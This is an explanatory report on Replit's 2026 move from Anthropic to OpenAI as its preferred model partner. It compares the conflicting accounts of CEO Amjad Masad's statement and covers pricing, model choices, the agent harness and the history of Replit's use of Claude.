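# Replit's shift from Anthropic to OpenAI as its preferred AI model partner (October 2026)

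## What Replit sells and how it depends on other companies' models

In October 2026 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that the company no longer works with the AI lab Anthropic and now partners with Anthropic's rival OpenAI. But the German news report *Streit um Partnerschaft* (2026) cites insiders as saying that the cooperation with Anthropic was still in place. Whether the two accounts conflict depends on what Replit buys from these labs and how much of its product it makes itself.

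### Replit's business

Replit sells a way to make software without writing code. A customer describes an app in ordinary language, and an AI system called Replit Agent plans, writes and tests it, then puts it online. Most people call this vibe coding, but Masad dislikes the term because the word "coding" scares off the people he most wants as customers.

Masad started the company in 2016 with his wife, the designer Haya Odeh. He had been a founding engineer at Codecademy, which teaches programming online, and then worked at Facebook. Replit began as a website where beginners could run code in a browser without installing anything. The company released Replit Agent in September 2024, and its business has grown very fast since.

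Replit's rate of growth is harder to establish. The firmest figure is its valuation. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026) reports that investors put in $400 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $9 billion, three times what Replit was worth after its previous round. The user and revenue figures come from Replit itself, in Platformer's summer 2026 interview *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*. The company counts more than 50 million people who build on it, including 85 percent of the Fortune 500, though one employee with an account may be enough to count a firm. It also expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of subscription income projected over a year, so Replit could reach that figure without collecting $1 billion in 2026.

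The research firm Sacra estimates Replit's annual recurring revenue at about $253 million in October 2025, up from $16 million at the end of 2024 (Asplund, *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY*). Replit would have to quadruple that in fourteen months to meet its target. Platformer gives a much lower figure for 2024, $2.8 million of revenue for the whole year. Some of the gap comes from comparing a full year's revenue with an annualized rate at year-end, but probably not all of it. Sacra's growth figure implies a rate of roughly $10 million by October 2024, which would have brought in more than $3 million in the last three months of that year alone. One of the two 2024 figures is probably wrong, though growth is steep with either.

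Replit makes money from subscriptions, which cost $20 a month for Core and $100 for Pro in August 2026, and from credits that customers use for heavier AI work. It also charges for hosting finished apps, based on computing time, requests, data transfer and database use.

### From a sentence to a published app

Labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI train the models that write apps for Replit's customers, and Replit pays to use them. These models are large neural networks that take in text and produce text, including program code. Replit's software sends requests to a lab's model and receives answers through a connection called an API. Replit also trains some models of its own. Masad told Platformer that he had recently trained one to estimate what a request will cost the user, but that is a much smaller project than training a model that can write the app.

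Replit's tutorials use a car-rental business named Velocity as their running example. Suppose its owner types that she wants a site where customers can see which cars are available and reserve one. Replit's software sends her sentence to a model, along with standing instructions, a list of the tools the model can use and any files already in the project. The model returns a plan, which Replit shows her as an ordered list of tasks that she can revise or approve before building starts.

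Building then works much as it does in any coding agent. The model produces text, such as the contents of a file or a command to run. It cannot save the file or run the command itself, so Replit's software does that and sends the output (often an error message) back to the model, which produces the next step. This loop repeats until the task is done. Replit's software in this loop, which gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and checks, is called the harness.

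All this happens inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where a bad command can do little harm to anyone else. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*, by Abdulhussein and two Replit colleagues (2026), describes how the company rebuilt this layer from November 2025 onwards. The team moved hundreds of millions of projects onto the new engine, which gives each one a lightweight virtual machine with its own copy of the core of the Linux operating system. Replit had been running sandboxes for nearly a decade by then, so this part of the product is much older than its AI. It works the same whichever lab's model wrote the code.

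Velocity's site also needs a database so that reservations survive a restart, a login for customers, and a way to take deposits. Replit supplies the database and a login system, and the model writes the code that connects them to the site. Replit Agent then tests the site in a real browser and sends any failures back to the model to fix. The harness saves checkpoints so the owner can return to an earlier version. When she publishes the site, it gets a public web address.

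From that point the app runs without the rented model, unless it has an AI feature itself. A customer who reserves a car is using ordinary code on a server. Replit also rents some of its servers. Anthropic's *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI*, an undated customer story, reports more than 100,000 Replit apps on Cloud Run, a Google hosting service.

Labs charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one, and they count both what goes into the model and what comes out. Because the harness resends much of the accumulated material on each turn of the loop, a long job uses far more tokens than the finished code contains. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) describes leaving one of OpenAI's models to run a programming project for 35 hours with its own helper agents. He estimated that it used around 4 billion tokens,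 and he got nothing of value from it. Replit is also moving towards longer jobs. In November 2026 it launched Missions, in which a group of agents works towards a goal within a budget (Replit, 2026). In Replit's own example, the agents built an internal monitoring system in two days on a budget of $3,000. Replit earns the difference between what customers pay for such work and what the labs charge, so the labs' prices matter a great deal to it.

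Some of the quality may be Replit's own doing, since harnesses clearly can improve a model's results, but the benefit seems to shrink as models get stronger. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports that earlier harness work had raised the performance of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, well above its baseline. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) examines results from the finance software company Ramp, which ran coding models both in their usual harnesses and in a bare generic one. The small GPT-6 Luna fell from 52.4 to 42.6 percent of tasks solved in the generic harness. Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5.2 fell only from 73.4 to 73.0 percent, and its Opus 5.5 gained a little.

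Naresh Jain's experiment in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026) suggests the same thing. Jain had agents build one web service ten times with a harness of specifications and checks and ten times without. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol passed every test in all twenty runs, so the harness only raised the cost of an attempt from about $0.41 to $2.68. With the harness, a cheaper model went from three successes in ten to ten in ten, and each success cost less than one of Sol's attempts without it. McAteer's *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (2026) attributes this pattern to training, in which models keep learning to do what parts of the harness did for them, after which engineers delete those parts.

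None of these tests used Replit's harness or involved customers who cannot read code, so the results apply only loosely to Replit. They still suggest that Replit could swap one top model for another without losing much, and that its engineering matters most when the model is small and cheap.

### The two suppliers and their models

Replit rents models from several labs at once. In July 2026, it published a list of models for its cheaper modes that included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two suppliers most relevant to this report, both sell models in different sizes. The larger models can usually do harder work, but they are slower and cost more per token.

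In autumn 2026, Anthropic's models ranged in size from Sonnet through Opus to Fable, according to Jozefiak's *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (2026). Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Harvey (2026), in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*, reported that it returned on 2 July with new guardrails and limited access. Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September. Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, had found Fable 5 powerful but slow and hard to understand, and judged Fable 5.1 stronger and easier to use. Opus 5.5 was in use by November, when micjm compared it with the others.

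OpenAI made three sizes of GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July 2026 (iClarified, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna for General Availability*, 2026). Luna is the small, cheap model and Sol is the strongest. The next generation, GPT-6, added a model above Sol called Astra. It must have come out between 2 September, when Reece was still waiting for it (*Astra*, 2026), and 7 September, by which time Ronacher had spent a weekend with it. GPT-6 Sol was in use by 13 October, the date of Jain's experiment. By the time Masad spoke, "Sol" could therefore mean either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol.

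micjm gives scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis of 21 for GPT-6 Luna, 52 for Opus 5.5 and 62 for Fable 5.2. The comparison is rough, because the scores are from November and Replit adopted an older Luna, GPT-5.6, in August. Still, the gap between Luna and Fable is large. It was much less clear which lab's best model was stronger. Jozefiak, who runs his own agent on Claude and says he likes it, called Astra a level above. Ronacher thought Astra was hugely impressive but did not know how to use it for real software engineering. By December 2026 Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

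### What "partnership" can mean

At its simplest, a partnership between an AI lab and an app company is a purchase. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on sale to developers in general through its API, and a company that buys access this way needs no special relationship with OpenAI. It can also leave by sending its requests elsewhere.

A company can also buy access to a model through a cloud provider. Anthropic's customer story describes Replit as a major Claude customer on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for renting models. A business development lead at Replit cites the convenience of having everything on one account: "You're not setting up multiple vendors." Under this arrangement, Replit could fall out with Anthropic and still offer Claude, because its account is with Google. The story is undated, so it doesn't prove that Replit was still buying Claude this way in October 2026.

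Labs give some customers early access, which lets them try a new model or feature before everyone else. This is useful to Replit because it has to adapt its harness to each new model. According to the same story, Replit's team valued its early access to new Claude features because it helped them plan what to build. OpenAI describes Replit as an "early user of GPT-3", its model from 2020.

Volume discounts are the hardest to judge from outside because the terms are usually private. OpenAI cut Luna's API price by 80 percent on 30 July 2026, and Forlini (2026), in *Replit taps OpenAI’s low-cost Luna model for new ‘Free Mode’*, reports that Replit's president, Michele Catasta, credited the cut with making the company's new Free Mode possible. But the cut was for developers using the API generally, including Replit's competitors, so it doesn't show whether Replit pays less than others do.

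The public sees only the last two forms, joint launches and default placement. In a joint launch, the lab and the app company announce a product together, as OpenAI and Replit did with Free Mode on 19 August, when Catasta promised it was "the first of many launches". With default placement, customers get a certain lab's model unless they choose another. Free Mode made OpenAI the default for everyday work on Replit's Core and Pro plans. Being the default is valuable to a lab because many customers will never switch models. Replit decides which lab gets that position, although early access and discounts are up to the lab.

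A company can end any one of these arrangements and keep the others. Replit could stop launching products with Anthropic, make OpenAI's models the default, lose early access to new Claude models, and still buy Claude by the token for every customer who picks it. Masad could fairly describe that as no longer working with Anthropic, but someone at either company could also fairly say the partnership was still in place, because Replit would still be paying Anthropic every month.

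## What Masad said in October 2026 and what stayed in place

Masad said on stage at Disrupt in San Francisco on 15 October 2026 that Replit no longer worked with Anthropic and that OpenAI was now its partner. He gave cost, the partnership itself and model performance as the reasons. By 18 October, an unnamed person had contradicted Masad, and he had restated his position in milder terms.

Accounts of the talk disagree about its date. EconoTimes' *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests* gives 15 October, which was a Thursday, and an Arabic news report, البديل's *مسعد ينهي شراكة Replit مع Anthropic ويتجه لـ OpenAI* (2026), also gives the day as Thursday. *Replit adota OpenAI como padrão e abandona Anthropic*, by the Brazilian writer Rockweew (2026), gives Thursday the 17th, but the 17th was a Saturday. A banner in an earlier interview, *Replit’s Amjad Masad on the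 Cursor deal, fighting Apple*, lists the conference dates as 13 to 15 October, so Masad can't have spoken there on the 16th or 17th.

EconoTimes covers what seems to be the same appearance but does not mention Anthropic. It reports that Masad described Replit as a "self-driving company", in which AI agents gather the code and ticket details for a support request and employees decide how to reply. The remark about Anthropic may therefore not have been a planned announcement, though Rockweew presents it as one.

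### The three reasons

Masad said he thought ChatGPT was better now, loosely using the name of OpenAI's chatbot for the GPT models that Replit uses through the API. According to Rockweew, he said that public and private benchmarks put two of these models, Sol and Astra, ahead of the competition at building apps from scratch. (Replit has its own benchmark for this kind of work, ViBench.) Because he named Sol alongside Astra, he probably meant GPT-6 Sol, not the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *Streit um Partnerschaft* reports a broader claim, that OpenAI's models get consistently better results at vibe coding.

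Building from scratch is only part of what Replit's customers do. The owner of the car-rental business Velocity would build her site once and might then spend months changing it, and the best model for building the site may not be the best for changing it. Masad also limited his claim to the present, and such rankings go out of date quickly. Astra had been out for less than six weeks when he spoke, and by December both labs had newer top models.

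Neither Rockweew nor البديل gives figures for the cost argument. The Information published some later in October in *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. Parekh (2026) summarizes them in *AI*, a newsletter post of 26 October on the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI cut its prices for Replit by over 30 percent under a contract worth over $100 million a year, and Replit then moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI.

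That discount saves Replit at least $30 million a year compared with OpenAI's list prices, or about $43 million if the $100 million is the price after the discount. How much Replit saves compared with staying with Anthropic is unknown. It depends on what Anthropic would have charged and how many tokens each lab's models use for the same work.

The partnership is the vaguest of Masad's reasons, and البديل leaves it out. Parekh's summary suggests what Masad may have meant. Anthropic had given Replit a discount but refused to extend it unless Replit committed to spending more. This seems to have been Anthropic's general policy. In late September, The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic was strict about discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. Parekh adds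 that Anthropic ends a big customer's discount as soon as the customer reaches its contract limit, while OpenAI allows time to renegotiate.

A company that resells tokens can't easily absorb a sudden price increase, so Masad could fairly call Anthropic a poor partner for that alone. But then partnership and cost are largely the same reason for the shift.

The discount story also does not fit well with the argument from performance. Parekh says Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, which is hard to explain if Masad already thought OpenAI's models were clearly better. Masad may have made that plan before Astra came out in early September, then changed his mind about the models and the price at around the same time. But in Parekh's account, Replit moved because of the price.

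The switch took Replit a few hours of code changes and a few days for its products, less time than it had spent negotiating its earlier contract with Anthropic. Replit could presumably switch back just as fast, unless its contract with OpenAI commits it to a minimum spend. Parekh does not say whether it does.

### The denial and Masad's follow-up

On 17 October, البديل reported that a person who asked not to be named denied the partnership had ended and said it was continuing. Rockweew and *Streit um Partnerschaft* both refer to more than one source, but this is probably loose retelling, since Rockweew credits TechCrunch's report of the talk and adds no detail about a second person.

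It is unclear which company this person works for. Rockweew refers to sources close to the company, which seems to mean Replit, but البديل describes the person only as well informed. Someone at Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to play down the loss of a well-known customer because, according to Parekh, Anthropic was weeks away from going public. Someone at Replit might have wanted to reassure customers who use Claude. Neither البديل nor Rockweew reports what the person thought the partnership consisted of, so the denial is compatible with anything from a large contract to ordinary API purchases.

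In his own clarification after the panel, Masad said that Replit remains neutral about models and that users can still choose Claude or any other model it supports, according to Rockweew. He described OpenAI as Replit's preferred partner for powering Replit Agent, citing performance, economics and the strength of the partnership, the same reasons he had given on stage. In the words Rockweew quotes, he neither withdrew nor repeated the claim that Replit no longer worked with Anthropic.

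The two statements are hard to reconcile if taken literally, since calling one supplier preferred implies others. The milder statement is closer to how Replit looked from outside before the talk. In *Replit’s Amjad Masad on the Cursor deal, fighting Apple*, the interviewer told Masad that he worked closely with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and asked him to rank them.

Rockweew takes the clarification to mean that OpenAI's models are now the default, though the quoted words don't mention a default. It is a reasonable guess, and Free Mode had used OpenAI's models by default since August. For heavier work, however, Replit had software that could pick a different model for each part of a job.

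### Claude on Replit after the talk

Replit Agent users could already choose a model before October. In release notes of 31 July, Replit (2026) said users could select a mode (Lite, Economy or Power) and then pick the main model from those available in it. On 28 August, Replit described an Auto setting, available in Power and another mode called Max, that chooses the model and how much effort it puts into each part of the work. Users could also choose both themselves. So when Masad said users could still pick Claude, he was describing an existing control, and keeping it required no new agreement with Anthropic.

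According to the July notes, the available models vary by organization and by each user's authorization. Business customers bring in more than half of Replit's revenue, according to البديل, so many people who use Replit Agent at work may not control whether Claude appears on their list of models.

Replit was still running Anthropic's models almost seven weeks after the talk. An incident that Replit's status page called "Anthropic Models Facing Issues" began at 03:54 UTC on 2 December, according to a copy of the notice in outages.live's *Replit* (2026). At 04:21 Replit said it had found the root cause and was pushing a fix. If Replit could fix the fault itself, at least part of it was probably in Replit's own software, which would mean its engineers were still maintaining the connection to Claude.

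The notice refers to Anthropic models "on Replit" and does not name Replit Agent. Replit also offers Claude through AI Integrations, which its August documentation describes as a service that lets customers' own apps use models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others without a separate account at each lab. Velocity's owner could add a Claude chat assistant to her site even if GPT models had written all the site's code. So the December fault could have affected Replit Agent, AI Integrations or both.

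Replit had not dropped Anthropic's models, although that is the plainest reading of Masad's words. He said in October that users could choose them, and at least some part of Replit was running them in December. Replit was almost certainly still paying for them, whether it bought them from Anthropic or through a cloud provider such as Google.

It is less clear whether Replit still has its own contract with Anthropic. After Anthropic refused to extend the discount, Replit may have let the whole agreement lapse and kept buying Claude at list price, which would fit what Masad said on stage. Or it may have kept a smaller contract, which would make the anonymous denial straightforwardly true. The companies also haven't said whether Replit still gets early access to new Claude models or whether they plan more joint launches.

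Anthropic most likely went from being Replit's main supplier to being one of several, with Replit moving most of its spending to OpenAI and leaving Claude available to customers who want it. The shift was probably recent, since البديل notes that a Replit blog post from September described Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as still in production. If this explanation is right, Masad exaggerated on stage, and his follow-up was more accurate.

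### Reactions

There was little public reaction. Neither Rockweew nor البديل quotes a spokesperson for Anthropic or OpenAI, or names a customer, developer or investor who responded. The named reactions come from two people who write about the industry.

On 18 October, Rockweew called the change a significant blow to Anthropic, pointing to Masad's remark that Replit had until recently been one of Anthropic's five biggest customers. It also warned Brazilian developers that Replit might not pass any savings on to them.

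On 26 October, Parekh treated Replit as one case of a wider pattern. He argued that companies that resell models inside their own apps are the most price-sensitive AI customers and the quickest to switch. But his figures show a similar shift at Rippling, a human resources software company that uses AI to write its own code. Anthropic's models did 57 percent of Rippling engineers' coding work in May and 18 percent by October, while OpenAI's share rose from 16 to 52 percent. Rippling's chief executive told The Information that OpenAI was cheaper.

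Rockweew's "blow" looks small next to Anthropic's revenue, which was $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. If Replit had spent on Claude the entire $1 billion a year that it hopes to be earning by the end of 2026, that would be $250 million a quarter, or about 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue. A bill of $100 million a year, the minimum size of the OpenAI contract, would be about 0.2 percent. A customer of that size probably would not have been among Anthropic's top five in 2026, so either Replit's bill was much larger or Masad was thinking of an earlier period.

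The timing probably hurt Anthropic more than the lost revenue did. The company was about to go public with a share price that depended on its growth, which had slowed to 45 percent between the second and third quarters after revenue more than doubled in the quarter before.

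## Replit's reliance on Claude before October 2026

Replit became a large customer of Anthropic because its main product, Replit Agent, relied mostly on Claude models from its release in September 2024. Replit adopted several new Claude models within about a day of their launch. Masad and Replit's president, Michele Catasta, were still publicly praising Anthropic in May 2026.

### How Claude came to run Replit Agent

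Replit first tried to build its own models, hoping that its records of how people write and publish software would give it an edge. *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Masad once thought something like Replit Agent might not be possible this decade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed his mind, and Replit gave up on building its own model. Masad said in January 2025 that revenue had grown fivefold in six months.

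Albergotti singles out the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that set a record in October 2024 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Anthropic released that version on 22 October, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, so the first Replit Agent, launched in September, must have used the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. Catasta supports this in Anthropic's *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud*, a rewritten version of the older customer story about Vertex AI, where he recalls that Replit chose Claude "back when Sonnet 3.5 came out". But *The Problem Solvers*, another Anthropic marketing page, dates the choice to early 2024, before that model existed. Replit had a prototype by then, so an earlier Claude model may have run it, or the date may be wrong.

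According to Google Cloud's customer story *Replit: From idea to application in minutes*, the October version of Claude was so much better at coding and reasoning that Replit sped up its plans for the product.

Replit's engineers tried fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of one task, for hard steps such as editing files. LangChain's *Transforming how users build software from scratch, to code, to application* reports that fine-tuning brought no breakthrough and that the big improvement came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LangChain sells tools that Replit used to build and monitor the agent, so it had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

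Replit Agent also used its model's coding ability to call tools. It had more than 30, for jobs such as installing a package or creating a file. Normally a model calls a tool by filling in a structured request with the tool's name and settings, but Replit found this unreliable and had the model write each request as a short piece of simplified Python instead. Replit's software ran the tool if the code was valid and asked the model to try again if it wasn't. About 90 percent of the requests were valid, according to ZenML's *Building a Production-Ready Multi-Agent Coding Assistant*, a summary of a talk by Catasta.

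### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7

In release notes of 28 February 2025, Replit announced Agent v2, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ben's Bites' *What's new with Replit Agent v2* dates the launch to 25 February, one day after Anthropic released the model. Replit had rebuilt the agent from the ground up, which would have taken more than a day, so it almost certainly had the model before the public did. Its blog post, quoted in PulseAugur's *Replit launches AI Agent v2 with real-time design preview*, called the release a partnership with Anthropic's launch.

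In *Building Replit Agent v2*, a transcript of a 2025 conference interview, Catasta says the first version worked alone for a couple of minutes at most, while v2 often ran for 10 to 15. He credits both the new design and the new model.

Replit announced the move to Claude Sonnet 4 on 23 May 2025, again a day after Anthropic released it. In September, Replit released Agent 3, which it said could work for up to 200 minutes, but it did not name the underlying model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that month and Opus 4.5 in November, and users on Replit's forum were soon discussing both models in Agent. In the thread *Replit and sonnet 4.5*, one user found the new model cheaper in practice because it solved problems in fewer attempts. In *Anyone else hates Opus 4.5?*, one user wanted to pay extra to get Opus 4.1 back, while another had just built an app with Opus 4.5 and found it "incredibly good".

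Agent 4 came out in March 2026, according to Plushcap (2026), which summarizes company blogs. On 17 April, Replit moved Power mode, then its most capable setting, to Opus 4.7. According to the rewritten customer story, Agent 4 used Sonnet 4.6 for long stretches of ordinary development and Opus 4.7 for decisions about the app's overall structure and complicated changes across many files. Replit began using Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 that summer. Releasebot's *Replit Release Notes* (2026) shows that Replit added another Claude model, Haiku 5.5, to its model selector on 16 October, the day after Masad's talk.

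Catasta says that when Anthropic launched a new model, Replit launched its new agent the same day, and there was "an incredible marketing pop". His account fits v2 better than later versions. Agent 3 came out more than two weeks before Sonnet 4.5, and Agent 4 was already on sale when Opus 4.7 came out.

### What Claude did inside the product

The first Replit Agent was a small team of agents that ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A manager agent divided up the job, editor agents changed the files, and a verifier agent checked the result. Replit gave each agent only the tools it needed, because it found that an agent with too many tools made more mistakes. For the car-rental business Velocity, the manager might have given one editor the booking page, and the verifier would then have taken a screenshot and asked the owner whether the page worked.

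Asking the owner to test the app turned out to be a weak point. In *The 3 Pillars of Autonomy*, a write-up of his 2025 talk, Catasta says that users did not want to spend their time testing, and that people who can't code often can't give an agent the technical details it needs. Replit found in internal checks that more than 30 percent of individual features were broken when the agent first connected them, and that almost every app had at least one broken feature. Catasta gave no sample size. He calls the worst cases "painted doors". On Velocity's site, for example, a "Reserve" button might look fine but do nothing.

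Claude seemed to offer a way to automate app testing. In October 2024, Anthropic released an experimental ability called computer use, which let the model look at screenshots and control a cursor and keyboard. Anthropic said Replit was one of the companies trying it and was using it to build a feature that would evaluate apps while Replit Agent was still making them. Replit included automatic browser testing in Agent 3 in September 2025, but by then it mostly relied on a method other than computer use.

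In the version Catasta describes, the agent writes a test as a program that controls the browser. For Velocity, the program could reserve a car, reload the page and check that the booking is still there. The agent also reads logs and inspects the database, and it uses screenshots only when the other methods fail. Computer use is slow and expensive because the model has to look at the screen repeatedly. A test program runs without the model, and the agent can rerun it after later changes.

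According to Anthropic's customer story, which is supplier marketing, visual testing in Agent 4 is 3 times faster and 10 times more cost-effective than computer use. The figures are older than Agent 4. According to the write-up of Catasta's talk, they date from the launch of Agent 3, and the conditions of the comparison are poorly documented. But Catasta said in the talk that testing was roughly 10 times cheaper and 10 times faster.

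The comparison is between two ways of testing, not between Claude and another lab's model. Although the story credits the result to Claude's vision, most of the saving probably comes from replacing screenshots with code, so Replit could expect to keep much of it with any model that writes good test programs.

Some of the story's other figures are no firmer:

- It reports sessions of more than six hours without human input, a tenfold improvement over "previous agent capabilities". Six hours is a bit under twice Agent 3's maximum of 200 minutes, and more than twenty times a typical run of v2.
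- It gives Replit more than 50 million users in one place and more than 40 million in another.
- It has annual recurring revenue growing from $1 million to $240 million at the top of the page, and growing from $240 million further down.

Revenue did grow enormously while Replit used Claude, but the story makes no attempt to separate Claude's contribution from everything else Replit built.

From September 2025, Replit Agent could also build other agents from a customer's description, such as automations that ran on a schedule or answered messages in Slack or Telegram. Anthropic's story gives the example of a daily digest of tasks from the project tracker Linear. The guide to building agents in Replit's documentation uses the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for developers, so a customer who followed it could end up with an app that kept using Claude after Replit Agent had finished building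 it.

### How Replit bought Claude

For much of this period, Replit ran Claude through Google Cloud. Replit had moved there years earlier, after an outage at its previous provider, and had received credits through Google's program for startups. Its servers and databases were already on Google Cloud when it needed a model for Replit Agent, so it used Claude through Google's Vertex AI.

Catasta recalled that Replit sold access to Replit Agent for $25 a month and grew quickly from the first day. In the older of its two customer stories, Anthropic reports that Replit chose Claude on Vertex AI after evaluating several models, and that Replit also got early access to new Claude features through Vertex AI.

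The newer story refers to Google Cloud's Agent Platform instead of Vertex AI. It mentions Opus 4.7, so it must date from April 2026 or later, which means Replit was still getting at least some of its Claude models through Google that spring. Replit may have bought others directly from Anthropic. Replit's discount from Anthropic implies that the two companies negotiated prices directly, though Replit could still have paid through Google.

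Replit could also earn money through Anthropic. Businesses that have committed to spend a certain amount with Anthropic can put part of it towards Replit through the Claude Marketplace listing *Software development platform*. In June 2026, Replit also became available inside Claude, letting people create and update Replit apps from a conversation. Replit had a similar arrangement with ChatGPT. Replit could keep selling through Anthropic in these ways even if it stopped using Claude as its main model.

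Neither customer story gives the share of Replit's spending or traffic that went to Anthropic. The best evidence is The Information's report that Replit moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, which suggests that Anthropic had been getting more than half of that spending.

### Other labs' models at Replit

Replit never relied on Claude alone. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 years before it had an agent, and the first Replit Agent used a small OpenAI model for background jobs (ZenML calls it "GPT-4 mini", probably meaning GPT-4o mini). This model compressed the record of earlier steps so that the main model had less to process, and did various "watchdog" tasks. Replit also fine-tuned its own embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find the files relevant to a request.

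Google's models had a more visible role. In December 2024, Replit launched Assistant, a tool for quick edits that used about a fifth as many credits as Replit Agent. According to Google Cloud's story, Assistant ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast and cheap model. A user might have had Claude build a site and Gemini change the color of a button. Replit moved Assistant's advanced mode to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and retired Assistant at the end of that year.

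In November 2025, Replit chose Google's Gemini 3 for Design Mode, a main feature that made mockups and simple websites in under two minutes. Customers could then convert a design into a full app. Replit named Google's model in the announcement.

In his 2025 interview, Catasta said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the foundation of the agent and that Replit used smaller models for supporting tasks where speed mattered more than quality. Replit had also tested models from DeepSeek, but the leading labs were improving so fast that he saw little point in spending much time on open models.

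In 2025, Replit's customers could not choose the main model, though they could by July 2026. Replit tuned its instructions closely to one model, and Catasta said maintaining three sets of them would be a lot of work. Claude was therefore much harder to replace than it was in October 2026, when switching to OpenAI reportedly took a few hours of code changes.

### What Masad and Catasta said about Claude

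In Anthropic's older story, Catasta called Claude "by far the best model available" for the agent's work, which was mostly code. In the newer one, he said Anthropic had offered "the best coding models on the market" since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He compared getting early versions of its models to receiving "a shiny toy at Christmas".

These remarks come from Anthropic's marketing pages for Claude, so they are poor evidence of how Replit ranked the models privately. He was more measured in his 2025 interview, at an event Anthropic did not run. He called Replit "heavy users of the Sonnet models" but said Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was following a similar approach. He expected all the top models to be trained for longer independent work within months.

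Masad was enthusiastic too, but any competitor could pay to use the same Claude model, and he saw the risk early. In January 2025 he told Albergotti that Replit had got this far without using its own data, and asked, "what is the durable moat?"

Cost had also long been a concern. When Catasta discussed the first Replit Agent, he ranked accuracy first, cost second and speed last because he assumed the best models would keep getting cheaper. By 2025 he considered cost almost as important as performance. When asked, he said he still feared that a popular agent would bankrupt him.

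Replit and Anthropic showed no public sign of a falling-out in spring 2026. On 6 May, Catasta appeared with an Anthropic employee at Anthropic's event in San Francisco, in a session listed as *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026). Anthropic's Claude account on X later posted about Catasta and Replit's 50 million users; Blockchain.News' *Claude Powers Replit to 50M builders* (2026) dates the post to 27 May. Masad replied that it had been "super fun working with Anthropic" to find the limits of what Claude could do.

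Less than five months later, he gave both model performance and the partnership as reasons for choosing OpenAI. He may well have changed his mind about performance, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in between. Better models don't explain why he became unhappy with the partnership, but the dispute over Anthropic's discount might, if it escalated after May.

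## Free Mode, the August 2026 launch with OpenAI, and the cost of models

Replit was publicly moving towards OpenAI two months before Masad's talk. On 19 August 2026 the two companies launched Free Mode, which lets subscribers use Replit Agent without spending credits and runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small, cheap model. Cost clearly mattered in that choice, because Anthropic had no model close to Luna's price. Cost is a weaker explanation for choosing OpenAI for harder work, since in October the two labs charged the same list price for their best models.

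### How Free Mode works

Every new session on the Core and Pro plans starts in Free Mode, a default that Catasta described to Forlini as "radical". Suppose the owner of the car-rental business Velocity asks for a page with her opening hours. Luna can handle that, and the owner pays nothing beyond her subscription. If she then asks for prices that vary with season, mileage and past damage, Replit Agent may decide that the job needs a stronger model. OpenAI's *Replit expands access to software creation with GPT‑5.6 Luna* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as that model. Afterwards, the work returns to Luna with the project's context intact.

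Catasta described this hand-off as automatic, but Replit Agent asks before making one that will cost money. According to Replit's help page, the owner can approve the paid mode for that one request or tell the agent to continue in Free Mode. She could build the whole site in Free Mode, but she couldn't generate a video for it.

Users cannot choose the model in Free Mode. Replit's guide says that Replit selects it for each request, while Forlini reports that Free Mode uses only Luna. Both can be true if Replit is mostly deciding when a job is too hard for Luna.

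To use Claude, she has to switch to one of the paid modes, Power or Max, which draw on her monthly credits. For the launch, Replit renamed Economy to Power and the old Power to Max. From August, an OpenAI model came with the subscription, while Claude cost extra. That probably drew some everyday work away from Anthropic, whether or not customers preferred Luna. It would have had less effect on large companies, because Free Mode isn't available in Enterprise workspaces.

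### Why "free" needs a subscription

Replit pays OpenAI for every token that Luna reads or writes, including in Free Mode, which Replit's help page describes as "not a free plan on its own". Subscription fees have to cover that bill, so Replit limits how much each customer can use. Core and Pro have an allowance that resets every five hours and a weekly limit, which is higher on Pro. A customer who reaches a limit can wait or switch to a paid mode.

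The help page also lists Free Mode for Starter, the plan below Core, although Forlini reports that it requires a paid subscription. AlternativeTo's *Replit restructures plans with lower Core pricing* describes Core as the cheapest paid plan, so Starter users evidently pay nothing. The launch changed little for them, because Replit renamed their existing Lite mode Free Mode and kept its limits. Paying customers gained more, since they had been spending credits on small jobs and could now save them for large ones.

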